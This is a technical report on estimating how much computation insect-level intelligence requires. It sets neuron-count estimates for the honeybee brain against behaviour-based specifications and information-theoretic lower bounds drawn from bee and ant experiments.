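# Estimating the Compute Needed for Insect-Level Intelligence from Behaviour

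## What is being estimated, and the two ways to estimate it

The aim is to estimate how large a computer would be needed to do what an insect does. A honeybee, for example, leaves its hive, finds flowers, learns what the rewarding ones look like and flies home, all with a brain of about one cubic millimetre. There are two ways to make the estimate. In a neuron-based estimate, the estimator counts the nerve cells (neurons) and the connections between them (synapses), assigns each an amount of arithmetic, and multiplies. In a behaviour-based estimate, the estimator lists what the insect does and, without using those counts, works out the minimum calculation these tasks require and how much is known to be enough.

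The answer matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence because some of them use brains as a yardstick. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, for example, guessed the size of a future, economically transformative AI system from the computation of the human brain. No machine at the time could do everything a human does, so nobody could test this method by comparing machines with humans. Insects are the simplest animals whose abilities can be compared with those of machines. Both bees and computer programs can sort pictures into categories, for instance. Cotra argued that vision programs were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, then an intern at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, examined that claim in 2021, which required her to estimate how much computation a bee uses.

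### Units, and what a number means

Compute is the amount of calculation a system performs. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, so each counts as two FLOP. In this report, 1e9 means a one followed by nine zeros. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put a graphics processor that then cost roughly $10,000 at about 1e14 FLOP/s.

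Running compute is what a finished system uses while it performs the task, and training compute is the total used beforehand to produce that system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. Bees complicate this division a little because they learn about flowers while performing the task. That learning takes place in a brain that is already working, so it belongs with running compute. Shor's intuition was similar: she thought a bee's lifetime learning was closer to a finished language model picking up a new task from examples in front of it than to the training of that model. It is less clear what corresponds to training in an insect, since so much of an insect's ability comes from evolution.

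Memory is a separate limit from arithmetic, but a program can use more of one to reduce its need for the other. Carlsmith reports that when Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program used extra FLOP to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step. Conversely, a table listing the right movement for every possible sensory input would need almost no arithmetic but an enormous amount of memory. A FLOP/s figure therefore means little without some assumption about memory. Carlsmith sensibly assumes that the machine has enough memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, but far less than such a table would need.

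An upper bound is an amount of compute that is enough for the task, though less might do. A lower bound is an amount below which no system could do the task. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a bridge. If an existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a second one across the same river, but the count doesn't show whether a cleverer design could use far fewer.

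A brain sometimes uses far more compute than a task requires. Shor gives the example of arithmetic. A computer can add two six-digit numbers with a single FLOP, while a person takes a couple of seconds, using a brain equivalent to about 1e15 FLOP/s on Carlsmith's central guess. Brains may be much closer to the minimum compute on the tasks they evolved for. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the human brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this idea, and whether it applies to bees is unknown.

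One working example establishes an upper bound, but a lower bound has to hold for every possible system, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs an argument from the task itself. "Enough" compute always means enough given the right software, which may be very hard to write or train.

### The honeybee by neuron count

Carlsmith calls the neuron-based approach the mechanistic method. In its basic form it treats the brain as traffic between cells. A neuron receives signals through its synapses, and when their combined effect crosses a threshold it fires a brief electrical pulse, a spike, which travels on to the synapses it makes with other cells. A simulation then has to reproduce the effect of each spike that reaches a synapse and each neuron's "decision" whether to fire:

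FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

For the honeybee, Shor used a million neurons and a billion synapses, citing a 2001 review by Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa for both. (The BioNumbers database entry *Number of neurons in brain* quotes the review's neuron count as about 960,000.) The remaining entries are ranges. Shor worked out only the central case. Of the outer columns below, one uses all her low values and the other all her high values.

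| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **All 1e9 synapses, FLOP/s** | 1e8 | 3e9 | 1e11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 1e2 | 1e4 | 1e6 |
| **All 1e6 neurons, FLOP/s** | 1e8 | 1e10 | 1e12 |
| **Whole brain, FLOP/s** | 2e8 | 1.3e10 | 1.1e12 |

The central estimate is 3e9 plus 1e10, or 13 billion operations a second. The range runs from about 2e8 to about 1e12, a factor of more than 5,000. If the errors in the separate entries are independent, they probably don't all fall on the same side, so the plausible range is somewhat narrower. It isn't much narrower, because the compute per neuron alone spans four powers of ten and accounts for about three quarters of the central total and nine tenths of the high one.

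The range of estimates depends mainly on how much compute the estimator assigns to each cell and each spike, so better cell counts would do little to narrow it. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, estimated that the honeybee brain has about 613,000 cells, while an earlier estimate from brain sections was about 850,000. Going from a million neurons to 613,000 lowers the neuron term by less than a factor of two.

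Shor took those compute figures from Carlsmith's work on the human brain and assumed that a bee's neuron needs the same compute as a person's, though she said she was very uncertain about this. The uncertainty is easier to judge when we know where each figure came from.

The rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second is based mainly on energy limits. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex's energy supply could sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 under assumptions that all tend to understate the energy each spike uses. His calculation did not consider insects. Shor mentions evidence that smaller animals perceive changes over shorter intervals than large ones do, which suggests that their synapses may be more active. A tenfold higher rate would triple her central total.

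The low estimate is one FLOP per spike, enough for the program to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's running total. The high estimate of 100 FLOP leaves room to model how a synapse's effect rises and decays over some milliseconds, for which another researcher, Rahul Sarpeshkar, had allowed 40 FLOP.

Carlsmith estimated that firing decisions take 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s across the 1e11 neurons of a human brain, or 1e2 to 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron. The low end corresponds to one very simple threshold operation every ten milliseconds. The high end corresponds to the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, which a computer solves 10,000 times a second at 120 FLOP each time. Shor's central value of 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron is close to the compute used by Izhikevich's much less demanding model, which takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. The range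 is wide partly because neuroscientists disagree about which of these models captures what matters about a neuron.

The compute needed could also exceed the top of the range. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 result by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s, so a million of them would need 2e16 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the high figure in the table. Carlsmith gave this little weight because it was one unpublished study at the time and a smaller network might do the same job. The neuron also belongs to the mammalian cortex. Still, the result shows how much modelling the biology in more detail can change the estimate. Shor's sum also has no term for learning, which is an odd omission for an animal that learns about flowers. Judging by several of the experts Carlsmith consulted, including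 learning might double the compute needed.

### Neurons that do not spike

Many insect neurons signal without spikes, which is the most awkward difference between insects and humans for this method. Their voltage varies smoothly and controls how much transmitter (the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse) they release. Schenk and Gaudry (2023), in *Nonspiking Interneurons in the Drosophila Antennal Lobe Exhibit Spatially Restricted Activity*, recorded from one class of cell in the fruit fly's first smell-processing centre and saw a clear response to odours but no spikes. They note that earlier researchers had observed non-spiking local neurons in the smell systems of many other insects. In the American cockroach, according to *Odor processing in the cockroach antennal lobe*, only one of the two main types of local neuron in the same region spikes. The fly's T4 and T5 cells, which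 detect motion, may be an intermediate case. *Distribution and voltage dependence of ion channels shape single-neuron computations* describes a sodium channel in these cells that switches on and shuts off at voltages less than 2 millivolts apart, where about 20 is typical. This might interfere with spiking.

It is unclear how common such cells are across a whole insect brain. These spikes depend on a sodium channel encoded by a single gene, but a survey of that gene's activity would miss non-spiking cells like those Schenk and Gaudry studied. They found the gene's transcript (the working copy from which a cell builds the protein) in their non-spiking cells too, with no significant difference in amount from spiking ones. The non-spiking cells apparently failed to turn the transcript into channels.

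A cell like this is a problem for the formula because its spike rate is zero, so the synapse term counts no compute for its output, although the output never stops. A simulation would have to update those synapses at short, regular intervals instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the bee's synapses worked this way and that the program updated each one every millisecond, using one FLOP per update. Those synapses alone would need 1e11 FLOP/s, nearly eight times Shor's central figure for the entire brain. Updating them every ten milliseconds, which might be adequate for a slowly changing voltage, would reduce this to 1e10 FLOP/s, but nobody knows which interval is right.

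The neuron term is also a problem. Schenk and Gaudry found that odour responses in the cells they studied stayed confined to particular regions, and they infer that activity in one part of such a cell does not spread to the rest. If so, each cell acts as several more or less separate units, and counting cells underestimates the number of units.

### Why start from behaviour

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the purpose. If Shor's assumed compute ranges are roughly right, the neuron-based estimate is precise enough to show that a bee's computation would fit on ordinary hardware, since even the high figure is about a hundredth of the capacity of that 2020 graphics processor. The estimate is less useful for comparing animals with machines, because the roughly thousandfold gap Shor later found between bees and an image classifier is smaller than the range of the bee estimate.

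More anatomy may narrow the range eventually, but the record so far counsels patience. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, Carlsmith noted, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. A behaviour-based estimate needs no spike rates and no price per neuron. It has weaknesses of its own, mostly to do with what counts as matching the animal, but they are different weaknesses, and that makes it worth having even for someone who trusts the neuron counts. (Hybrids exist too, such as the scaling methods of Hans Moravec and Carlsmith, which cost one part of a brain by a machine that does the same job and extrapolate to the rest.)

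The estimator first defines the competence, meaning which tasks the insect performs, how accurately and quickly it performs them, and under what conditions. For each task, the estimator then looks for a lower bound by asking what any system would have to calculate or remember, and for an upper bound by finding the smallest program or robot that already does the task. The estimator then adds up the bounds across tasks, with some allowance for machinery that several tasks share and for abilities that nobody has tested. Finally, the estimator checks the total against independent figures, including the neuron-based range.

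## Defining the competence to be matched

The compute needed for insect-level intelligence cannot be estimated until someone specifies what the machine has to do. Bees can tell blue from yellow, and they can fly a kilometre over farmland and find their way home, but matching them at these two tasks takes very different amounts of compute. Each task therefore needs a stated sensory input, accuracy, time limit and range of conditions. Without a time limit, a computer that took an hour to control each wingbeat could count as a match. If the sensory input is not specified, a programmer could give the machine the number of flowers in view, even though extracting that number from an image may take most of the computation.

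### Which insect, and under what conditions

The estimator should choose one species and use it throughout. Experimenters have trained both honeybees and bumblebees on similar tasks, but no real insect would meet a specification that combined the best results from both.

The estimator also has to choose whether to match an individual insect or a colony. In *The Mind of the Bee*, Chittka lists some of the things bees do by instinct, such as building hexagonal combs, controlling the climate of the hive, harvesting nectar, pollen, resin and water over a large territory, and telling each other where to find them. Bees do much of this together. An estimate of the compute of one bee's brain should therefore include only what a single worker contributes, for example to controlling the hive's temperature.

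Whether the competence to be matched includes landmark counting depends on whether the standard is average or best performance. Chittka and Geiger reported in 1995 that honeybees can use the number of landmarks they have passed to judge where a feeder is. *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later field study that tracked individual bees by radar. Most went by the distance they had flown, and only a clear minority searched near the landmark with the right number. In a laboratory version, where the experimenters could manipulate the cues, bees learned the number, up to about four. Landmark counting therefore belongs in a specification based on the best bees or on laboratory performance, but the average forager in the field apparently manages without it.

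The problem can change entirely if the machine must cope with new situations. Zhang (2006), in *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee*, describes mazes made of 20 boxes, in which a green square marked the correct exit from each box. Bees that had learned to follow the squares as far as the third box immediately followed them through the rest of the maze, and then through a rearranged one. For a single fixed maze, a machine could store the correct exit from each box, which takes at most 40 bits with four possible exits per box. To handle any such maze, a machine must find a green square in whatever it sees, which is a vision problem.

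### Do bees count?

The dispute over bee counting is the best-documented case of researchers describing the same kind of behaviour in very different ways. In *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019) trained 14 free-flying honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee entered a chamber and saw a sample card with up to five shapes, all blue or all yellow. It then flew into a second chamber and chose between two more cards. The correct card had one more shape than the sample if the sample was blue, and one fewer if it was yellow. The bee got a drop of sugar solution for a correct choice and a drop of bitter quinine for a wrong one.

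After 100 such choices, each bee took four tests of ten choices each, with plain water at both cards. The sample always had three shapes, a number the bees had never seen on a sample card in training, and the shapes were also new.

| Colour of the sample | Shapes on correct card | Shapes on wrong card | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (add one) | 4 | 5 | 72.1% |
| Blue (add one) | 4 | 2 | 66.4% |
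| Yellow (subtract one) | 2 | 1 | 63.6% |
| Yellow (subtract one) | 2 | 4 | 67.9% |

All four scores are clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Howard and colleagues concluded that the bees kept the rule in long-term memory and manipulated the number in working memory, which amounts to simple arithmetic. In a companion article, *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019), they describe the shortcuts they guarded against. The total area of the shapes was the same on every card. A bee that always chose the card most like the sample would fail in training whenever the wrong card had the same number of shapes as the sample. A bee that chose the larger number after blue would fail whenever the wrong card had more shapes than the correct one.

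None of these shortcuts alone reproduces the test scores, but a mixture of two comes close. Suppose a bee picked the card nearest in number to the sample on two thirds of its choices, and on the other third picked the larger number after blue and the smaller after yellow. It would score 67% in all four tests. The same mixture would have scored only about 64% in training, where the bees reached about 80%, so they probably did not use it. Still, more than one explanation could fit four averages near two thirds.

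According to the review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, Shaki and Fischer objected that the transfer tests were too easy and that Howard's group should have compared sums with the same answer, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1. Howard's group replied that it had used thousands of different patterns and controlled for several visual cues. Rafael Núñez, a cognitive scientist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Have you heard the buzz*, accepted that the bees could tell quantities apart but doubted that they understood exact numbers.

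MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested directly whether bees use cues other than number. They used cards from an earlier experiment by Howard's group, in which bees learned to choose the card with more shapes, or the one with fewer, and seemed to treat an empty card as less than one. Black area was constant across these cards, but other properties rose with number. The total length of the shapes' edges had a correlation of 0.93 with number, and spatial frequency, a measure of how often light and dark alternate across the card, had a correlation of 0.92. The convex hull, the area inside a string pulled tight around all the shapes, correlated more weakly (0.44).

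MaBouDi and colleagues trained ten bees to choose cards with more shapes and ten to choose cards with fewer, until each got at least eight out of ten consecutive choices right, which took about 41 choices on average. With new shapes and no reward, the bees then chose correctly 71.3% of the time, so by the usual standard they had learned the numerical rule. In the next test, all the cards had two shapes but differed in edge length, hull and spatial frequency. A bee that was counting would have had no preference, but the bees followed the visual cues in 67.5% of their choices. In the last test, the cards with two shapes had greater edge length, hull and spatial frequency than the cards with three, and the bees followed the numerical rule only 36.7% of the time.

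This is strong evidence about the task of choosing more or fewer, but weaker evidence about the arithmetic experiment, which used different cards and a harder rule. If MaBouDi's result also applied there, the bees would have judged how busy each card looked rather than number, but they would still have had to remember how busy the sample was and then choose a card slightly busier or plainer, depending on the colour.

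*Stimuli that fit* (Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, 2026) is the latest reply, from a team that includes Howard and most of her original co-authors. They recalculated the cards' properties for a bee's eyes, which resolve only coarse patterns. They argue that MaBouDi's analysis left out the low spatial frequencies that bees rely on and may have produced a false link between frequency and number. ScienceAlert reports that after the correction, cards with more shapes no longer consistently contain more detail that a bee could see. Zanon told an interviewer (Giusti, 2026, *The Math Skills of Honey Bess*) that bees have a quick sense of how many items are in view, which he distinguished from human counting with symbols.

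The reanalysis weakens the case that spatial frequency explains the earlier results. It doesn't by itself explain why MaBouDi's bees chose against number when the cues conflicted, since edge length and hull conflicted with number too. Bees may well be able to use number but prefer an easier cue when one is available. Researchers have not settled the question. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) still lists rudimentary arithmetic and an understanding of zero among the abilities that experiments have demonstrated.

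### How the description changes the cost

For the estimator, the more impressive description is not necessarily the more expensive one. If the task is "add one to three", a computer needs a single FLOP. MaBouDi and colleagues built a network of nine model neurons that learns to choose more or fewer from spatial frequency alone, and it reproduced several of the results that Howard's group had taken as signs of number sense, including the placing of an empty card below one. Its decision neuron adds up seven weighted inputs, which takes 14 FLOP for each card. (Vasas and Chittka have a counting circuit of only four neurons.)

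The nine-neuron model takes the card's spatial frequency as input, so something else has to measure it first. MaBouDi and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the standard fast Fourier transform takes about 250,000 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much as the weighted sum. A bee's visual system may extract the same information with much less computation. If the task were instead to recognise objects in a natural scene, the estimator might use an image-recognition network such as ResNet-152, which takes around 1e10 FLOP per picture.

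These figures range from 1 to 1e10, and an estimator who uses the word "counting" loosely could arrive at any of them. Specifying the task by the animal's sensory input and its choice, and leaving out the processing in between, avoids much of this ambiguity. For example, a machine can pass or fail the task "Given two cards at a distance of 15 centimetres, pick the one with more shapes 71% of the time" whichever side is right about number sense. The cards still have to include the controls, because a shortcut that needs little compute may work on one set of cards and fail on the next.

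### Test scores and ability

The accuracy in the specification has to come from tests, but a test score is an imperfect measure of what the animal can do. If a bee choosing between two options knows the answer on some choices and guesses on the rest, a score of 80% means that it knew the answer 60% of the time. On the same assumption, the average of 67.5% in Howard's four tests means that the bees knew the answer 35% of the time. They may have been guessing on the other 65% of their choices, but other causes could also have lowered the score.

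Motivation affects how well an insect performs on a test. A test without reward gives a hungry insect little reason to be careful, and if the test goes on too long the insect may leave. Howard's group gave its bees ten rewarded choices between tests to keep them interested. Penalties also help. In 2013, Pahl, Si and Zhang reported in *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* that experiments consistently found insects unable to discriminate quantities above four. Howard's group later got honeybees to tell four from five by adding bitter quinine for wrong choices, so the earlier limit presumably came from the experimental procedure and not from the bees' brains.

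Eyesight can also limit an insect's score. A bee may fail to distinguish two finely detailed patterns because its eyes are too coarse, in which case the failure is not evidence of how much its brain can compute. A fair comparison would give the machine images blurred to match the bee's vision.

Some features of experiments inflate scores instead. If each choice brings sugar or quinine, the animal can learn during the test. A bee that guesses once between two kinds of target, then repeats whatever earned sugar and abandons whatever earned quinine, would average 90% over five choices without knowing any rule. MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020), in *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, found that bumblebees that had learned to compare the sizes of targets switched to a simpler strategy like this one after extensive training. Tests without reward,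 which both Howard and MaBouDi used, remove most of this problem but lower the animals' motivation.

A bee that needs 100 rewarded or punished choices to learn a rule has shown only that it can learn the rule with training, which is a weaker ability than already having the rule available when it forages. The specification should therefore state how much experience the machine may have. It should also allow for variation, since Howard and colleagues found that their 14 bees differed greatly in how they learned, with no consistent moment at which a bee suddenly grasped the rule.

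The published record probably overstates bees' abilities as well. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* observes that researchers often set out to demonstrate animal intelligence and may be satisfied once the animal succeeds, without asking how it did so. Failures get less attention, although they are just as useful for a specification. When Zhang's group gave bees a maze with no marks or other cues, the bees couldn't learn the route until the experimenters taught it to them box by box. A machine could therefore match a bee without being able to learn such a route on its own.

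### Lists of everything an insect does

Striking feats are a poor sample of what an insect does, so a more systematic approach would be to list all of its behaviours. Biologists call such a list an ethogram and sometimes compare species by the number of entries. Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, note that many insects have highly differentiated sets of movements and extensive social structures despite very small brains. They argue that brain size may be less related to the size of an animal's repertoire than one might expect. Some of the abilities they discuss, including a sense of number, may need very few neurons.

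A count of behaviours depends on how the observer divides them. An observer can count foraging as one behaviour or split it into take-off, cruising, landing, probing the flower and the flight home. Learning makes the division harder. A bee extends its tongue when sugar touches its antennae, and Giurfa describes how, after training, it does the same in response to a smell. One observer might record this as a new behaviour, and another as an old behaviour with a new trigger. If a bee can learn hundreds of smells, the first observer will count hundreds more behaviours than the second.

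Such counts are therefore not much use as multipliers. If an estimator multiplied the number of behaviours by an average compute per behaviour, splitting flight into take-off, cruising and landing would triple the estimate for flight, even though the bee's brain would be doing the same work. The count also gives extending the tongue the same weight as finding the way home. An ethogram is more useful as a checklist, because it lists abilities that nobody has thought to test in a maze and that the estimator might otherwise overlook.

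### A specification for a foraging honeybee

The specification below describes one forager at average performance. It centres on foraging because foraging uses flight, vision, smell, navigation and learning together, and because so much of the experimental evidence concerns foragers. Foraging also requires flexibility because, as Zhang notes, the flowers in bloom this week may be replaced next week by a different species somewhere else. A machine with a fixed list of flowers would soon fail.

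The learning rates come from Zhang. The 70% standard for learned cues is close to the bottom of the range in one of his experiments, where bees used the scent of mango or lemon to choose an exit. They chose correctly 84% and 93% of the time at first, and 70% and 75% after the experimenters changed which exit each scent signalled. The figure for comparing displays comes from MaBouDi. The flight distance, flight time and rate of safe return are round numbers chosen for the calculation, because a maze experiment cannot measure them. Arithmetic is optional because its interpretation is disputed and bees need so much training to learn it.

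| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Animal | One adult worker honeybee, already foraging, at average performance |
| Knowledge at the start | Any inborn skill, but no stored information about the particular flowers, routes or landmarks |
| Senses | Colour vision at a bee's resolution, smell, taste and a sense of its own movement; no ready-made labels or counts |
| Conditions | Outdoors in daylight, in unfamiliar places and among unfamiliar flowers |
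| Flight and homing | 1 km out and 1 km back, about three minutes each way, avoiding obstacles; safe return from at least 95% of trips |
| Learning flowers | A new odour in a few visits, a new colour in about 5, a new pattern in 20–30 |
| Learning a route | 3–4 visits, if the route is not a complex maze |
| Using learned cues | At least 70% correct when choosing between two flowers or two turns, without reward during the test; must follow a learned signpost in a new maze |
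| Comparing displays | Choose more or fewer shapes, from one to four, with 71% accuracy on new shapes; any visual cue allowed |
| Communication | On return, signal the distance and direction of the food |
| Optional extra | Add or subtract one according to colour, with 64–72% accuracy after 100 training choices |
| Excluded | Comb building, climate control, care of the young, and counting landmarks |

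## Lower bounds: what the behaviour cannot be done without

Behaviour alone can show the minimum memory an animal must have. Suppose an experimenter trains some bees to expect sugar on blue flowers and others on yellow, then shows both groups the same pair of flowers. If the groups reliably choose differently, something inside the bees must differ, because both groups see the same flowers. A machine that matches them needs at least two internal states. More generally, if N histories each lead to different behaviour in the same situation, the machine needs at least N states, or log2 N bits of memory. Eight histories need 3 bits and a thousand need about 10.

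The ant experiment in Ryabko and Reznikova (2009), *The use of ideas of Information Theory for studying "language" and intelligence in ants*, fits this argument well. Scouts learned which of 30 branches in a comb-shaped maze held syrup, returned to the nest and passed the location on to nestmates by touching antennae. At first the syrup was equally likely to be on any branch, and the contact lasted longer for higher-numbered branches. The experimenters then put the syrup on each of two branches, such as 10 and 20, a third of the time. When they made every branch equally likely again, the scouts' messages were much shorter, and their length now depended on the distance to the nearer of those two branches. A message about branch 11 had taken 70 to 82 seconds and now took 5 to 15.

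The ants' later behaviour depended on which branches had been favoured, so they must have retained that information, whether or not they can add and subtract, as Ryabko and Reznikova conclude. Storing one of the 435 possible pairs among 30 branches takes 8.8 bits. But the published correlations cover only three different trainings, so strictly the experiments show only the 1.6 bits needed to tell three histories apart.

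A lower bound on an animal's memory can't exceed the number of bits in its answers. Each of Howard's honeybees made 40 unrewarded choices between two cards, so no analysis of those choices could prove that a bee remembers more than 40 bits. To prove a kilobyte, an experimenter would need more than 8,000 yes-or-no answers from one animal, each depending on a different thing it had learned. Real memories are probably much larger than any such bound.

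### Allowing for mistakes

Counting states is simple when the animal is always right. When it makes mistakes, Fano's inequality gives the least information that its choices must carry about the correct answer. Suppose there are M equally likely options and the animal is wrong a fraction e of the time. An observer who sees only the animal's choice wants to work out which option was correct. The observer first has to find out whether the choice was right, which takes h(e) bits on average, where

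h(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2 (1 − e)

If the choice was wrong, the observer still has to find the correct option among the other M − 1, which takes at most log2 (M − 1) bits. Before seeing the choice, the observer lacked log2 M bits. The choice must therefore have supplied at least the difference:

information ≥ log2 M − h(e) − e log2 (M − 1)

Suppose an animal chooses correctly among four options 60% of the time, an accuracy that comes up again in comparisons of bees with image classifiers. Since log2 4 is 2, h(0.4) is 0.97 and 0.4 × log2 3 is 0.63, its choices carry at least 2 − 0.97 − 0.63 = 0.40 bits each, a fifth of what they would carry if the animal were always right.

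| Options | Correct choices | Score from guessing | Least information per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| 2 | 93% | 50% | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 60% | 25% | 0.40 bits |
| 25 | 77% | 4% | 2.8 bits |

The first row is the standard for learned cues in the honeybee specification, and the second is the best score in Zhang's scent experiment. These figures are small partly because every failure lowers the bound given by the inequality, including failures from boredom or poor eyesight.

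The last row comes from another of Ryabko and Reznikova's experiments, in which teams of ants set out after contact with a scout and went straight to the right branch on 117 of 152 trips. The mazes had at least 25 branches. The calculation assumes that the syrup was equally likely to be on any of 25, which may set the bound too high. In the 15 trips published for one maze, with 40 branches, the syrup was only ever on seven of them. If the ants had known which seven to consider, the bound would fall to 1.4 bits. On the other hand, teams that missed began searching the neighbouring branches, so their mistakes probably carried some information too, which Fano's inequality ignores.

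A figure like this is a lower bound on memory only if the animal could not perceive the answer when it chose. A bee comparing two cards can see both, so the information only has to pass from its eyes to its wings. But the ants had to remember the location, because the experimenters replaced the maze with a fresh one while the scout was in the nest, filled every trough with water and kept the scout away from the search.

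### What bees and ants tell their nestmates

The honeybee's waggle dance gives a clearer lower bound on memory than most maze experiments. After finding food, a forager returns to the hive and repeatedly runs in a straight line while waggling her body. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the food, and its duration indicates the distance. The hive is the same wherever she has been, so the information in the dance about the food's location must come from her memory.

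Schürch and Ratnieks (2015), in *The spatial information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, calculated how much a dance reduces an observer's uncertainty. They assumed that before the dance the food could be at any distance up to 14 km, the longest foraging flight in the literature. After the dance, the estimated distance had a typical error (standard deviation) of 147 metres. A bell curve of that width is as uncertain as an even spread over about 609 metres, so the dance narrows the range by a factor of 14,000/609, or 23, which is 4.5 bits of information. By a similar calculation, the dance gives 2.9 bits about direction, equivalent to picking out a sector of about 50 degrees. The total is 7.4 bits. A second method, which laid a grid over a map, gave 7.3 bits, enough to single out one place among about 160.

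J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway made the first calculation of this kind in 1954, using data from Karl von Frisch, who discovered the dance language. According to Schürch and Ratnieks, they got 2.0 bits for direction and did not calculate a figure for distance. It is odd that the older figure is lower, since von Frisch worked only with good dancers, which should have made the dance look more informative. A difference between subspecies may partly explain this.

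The total also depends on how far away the food could have been. Bees near Schürch and Ratnieks's laboratory in Sussex seemed not to forage beyond 7 km, and with that limit the dance conveys only 3.6 bits about distance. Either way, the dancer has to remember at least six or seven bits about where she has been. She may remember the place much more precisely than her dance can show, and any working robot navigator stores far more than seven bits.

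Ants can pass on routes as well as branch numbers. In Ryabko and Reznikova's other series of experiments, the maze was a tree that forked up to six times, with syrup at the end of one path. The experimenters chose that path by tossing a coin for each fork, so describing a route through six forks takes 6 bits. They put a scout on the syrup, let it walk home and meet its team, then removed it and let the others search a fresh maze. In 338 trials with two to six forks, the teams found the syrup without error far more often than chance allows. Every active scout managed the task with two forks, but only one or two managed it with six, so the 6-bit bound applies only to the best scouts.

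The number of bits also depends on how regular the route is. A scout took about 90 seconds to pass on six left turns, about 130 for an alternating route and 180 to 220 for irregular ones. "Six lefts" is a shorter message than a list of six unrelated turns, and the ants apparently shortened their messages for regular routes in a similar way.

Ryabko and Reznikova put the rate of communication at 0.74 bits a minute in one species and 1.09 in another, but these figures may actually be minutes per bit. They come from the slope of a line that gives contact time for each number of turns, which would naturally have that unit. In their published times for irregular routes in the first species, each extra turn adds about 44 seconds, or 0.74 minutes. That would make the rate about 1.4 bits a minute in the first species and 0.9 in the second. The correction hardly matters here, because slow communication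 doesn't imply that the brain computes slowly. A person dictating a telephone number also transmits very little information per second, although seeing the page and speaking take far more computation.

### Memory in a fly's movements

Behaviour can reveal internal states even when the animal learns nothing. Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz (2016), in *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior*, studied how far ahead a fruit fly's movements can be predicted. According to the review *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior*, they identified about a hundred recurring actions in videos of freely moving flies, including running and several kinds of grooming. They then looked for the description of the fly's behaviour that best predicted what it would do next, from 50 milliseconds to minutes ahead. The actions formed nested groups, and some patterns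 lasted far longer than any single movement.

Alba, Berman and colleagues found in *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian behavior* that correlations in a fly's sequence of actions last orders of magnitude longer than the probabilities of moving from one action to the next would predict. The fly must therefore carry some memory beyond its current action. Two flies that are both grooming their heads can be in different internal states and go on to behave differently.

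This long memory need not be large. Alba and colleagues compressed the hundred actions into two classes, and the long correlations remained. A label with two values can carry at most one bit about what the fly will do several minutes later. The fly probably needs somewhat more than one bit, because a two-way switch that flips at random would produce correlations that fade exponentially, and there are hints that the real ones fade more slowly. A few slowly changing variables might be enough, since even eight internal states would take only 3 bits.

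Measuring the total directly is hard. A hundred actions have about 10,000 possible transitions between them, and an hour of watching one fly yields only about 10,000 observed transitions. Over longer periods the fly changes, and pooling data from many flies blurs the differences between them. Some of the memory may also be outside the brain, for instance in how full the fly's gut is. A machine would still have to keep track of that memory, but counting it as computation by neurons would be a mistake.

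### Reading the inputs

The simplest lower bound on operations comes from the need to read every input that can change the output. Computer scientists model this with circuits made of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. In *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, Yianni and Allahyar (2026) give a short proof that a circuit whose output depends on N inputs needs at least N − 1 gates. Connecting N inputs and s gates into one network takes at least N + s − 1 wires. The gates accept at most 2s wires in total, so s must be at least N − 1.

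The same count applies to additions and other operations that combine two numbers. With round figures of 5,000 facets in each honeybee eye and 100 brightness readings a second from each facet, 10,000 readings arrive every hundredth of a second. Combining them takes at least 9,999 operations, or about 1e6 operations a second. Three colour readings from each facet would triple this rate, and faster sampling would raise it in proportion. A program could lower it by packing several coarse readings into one number.

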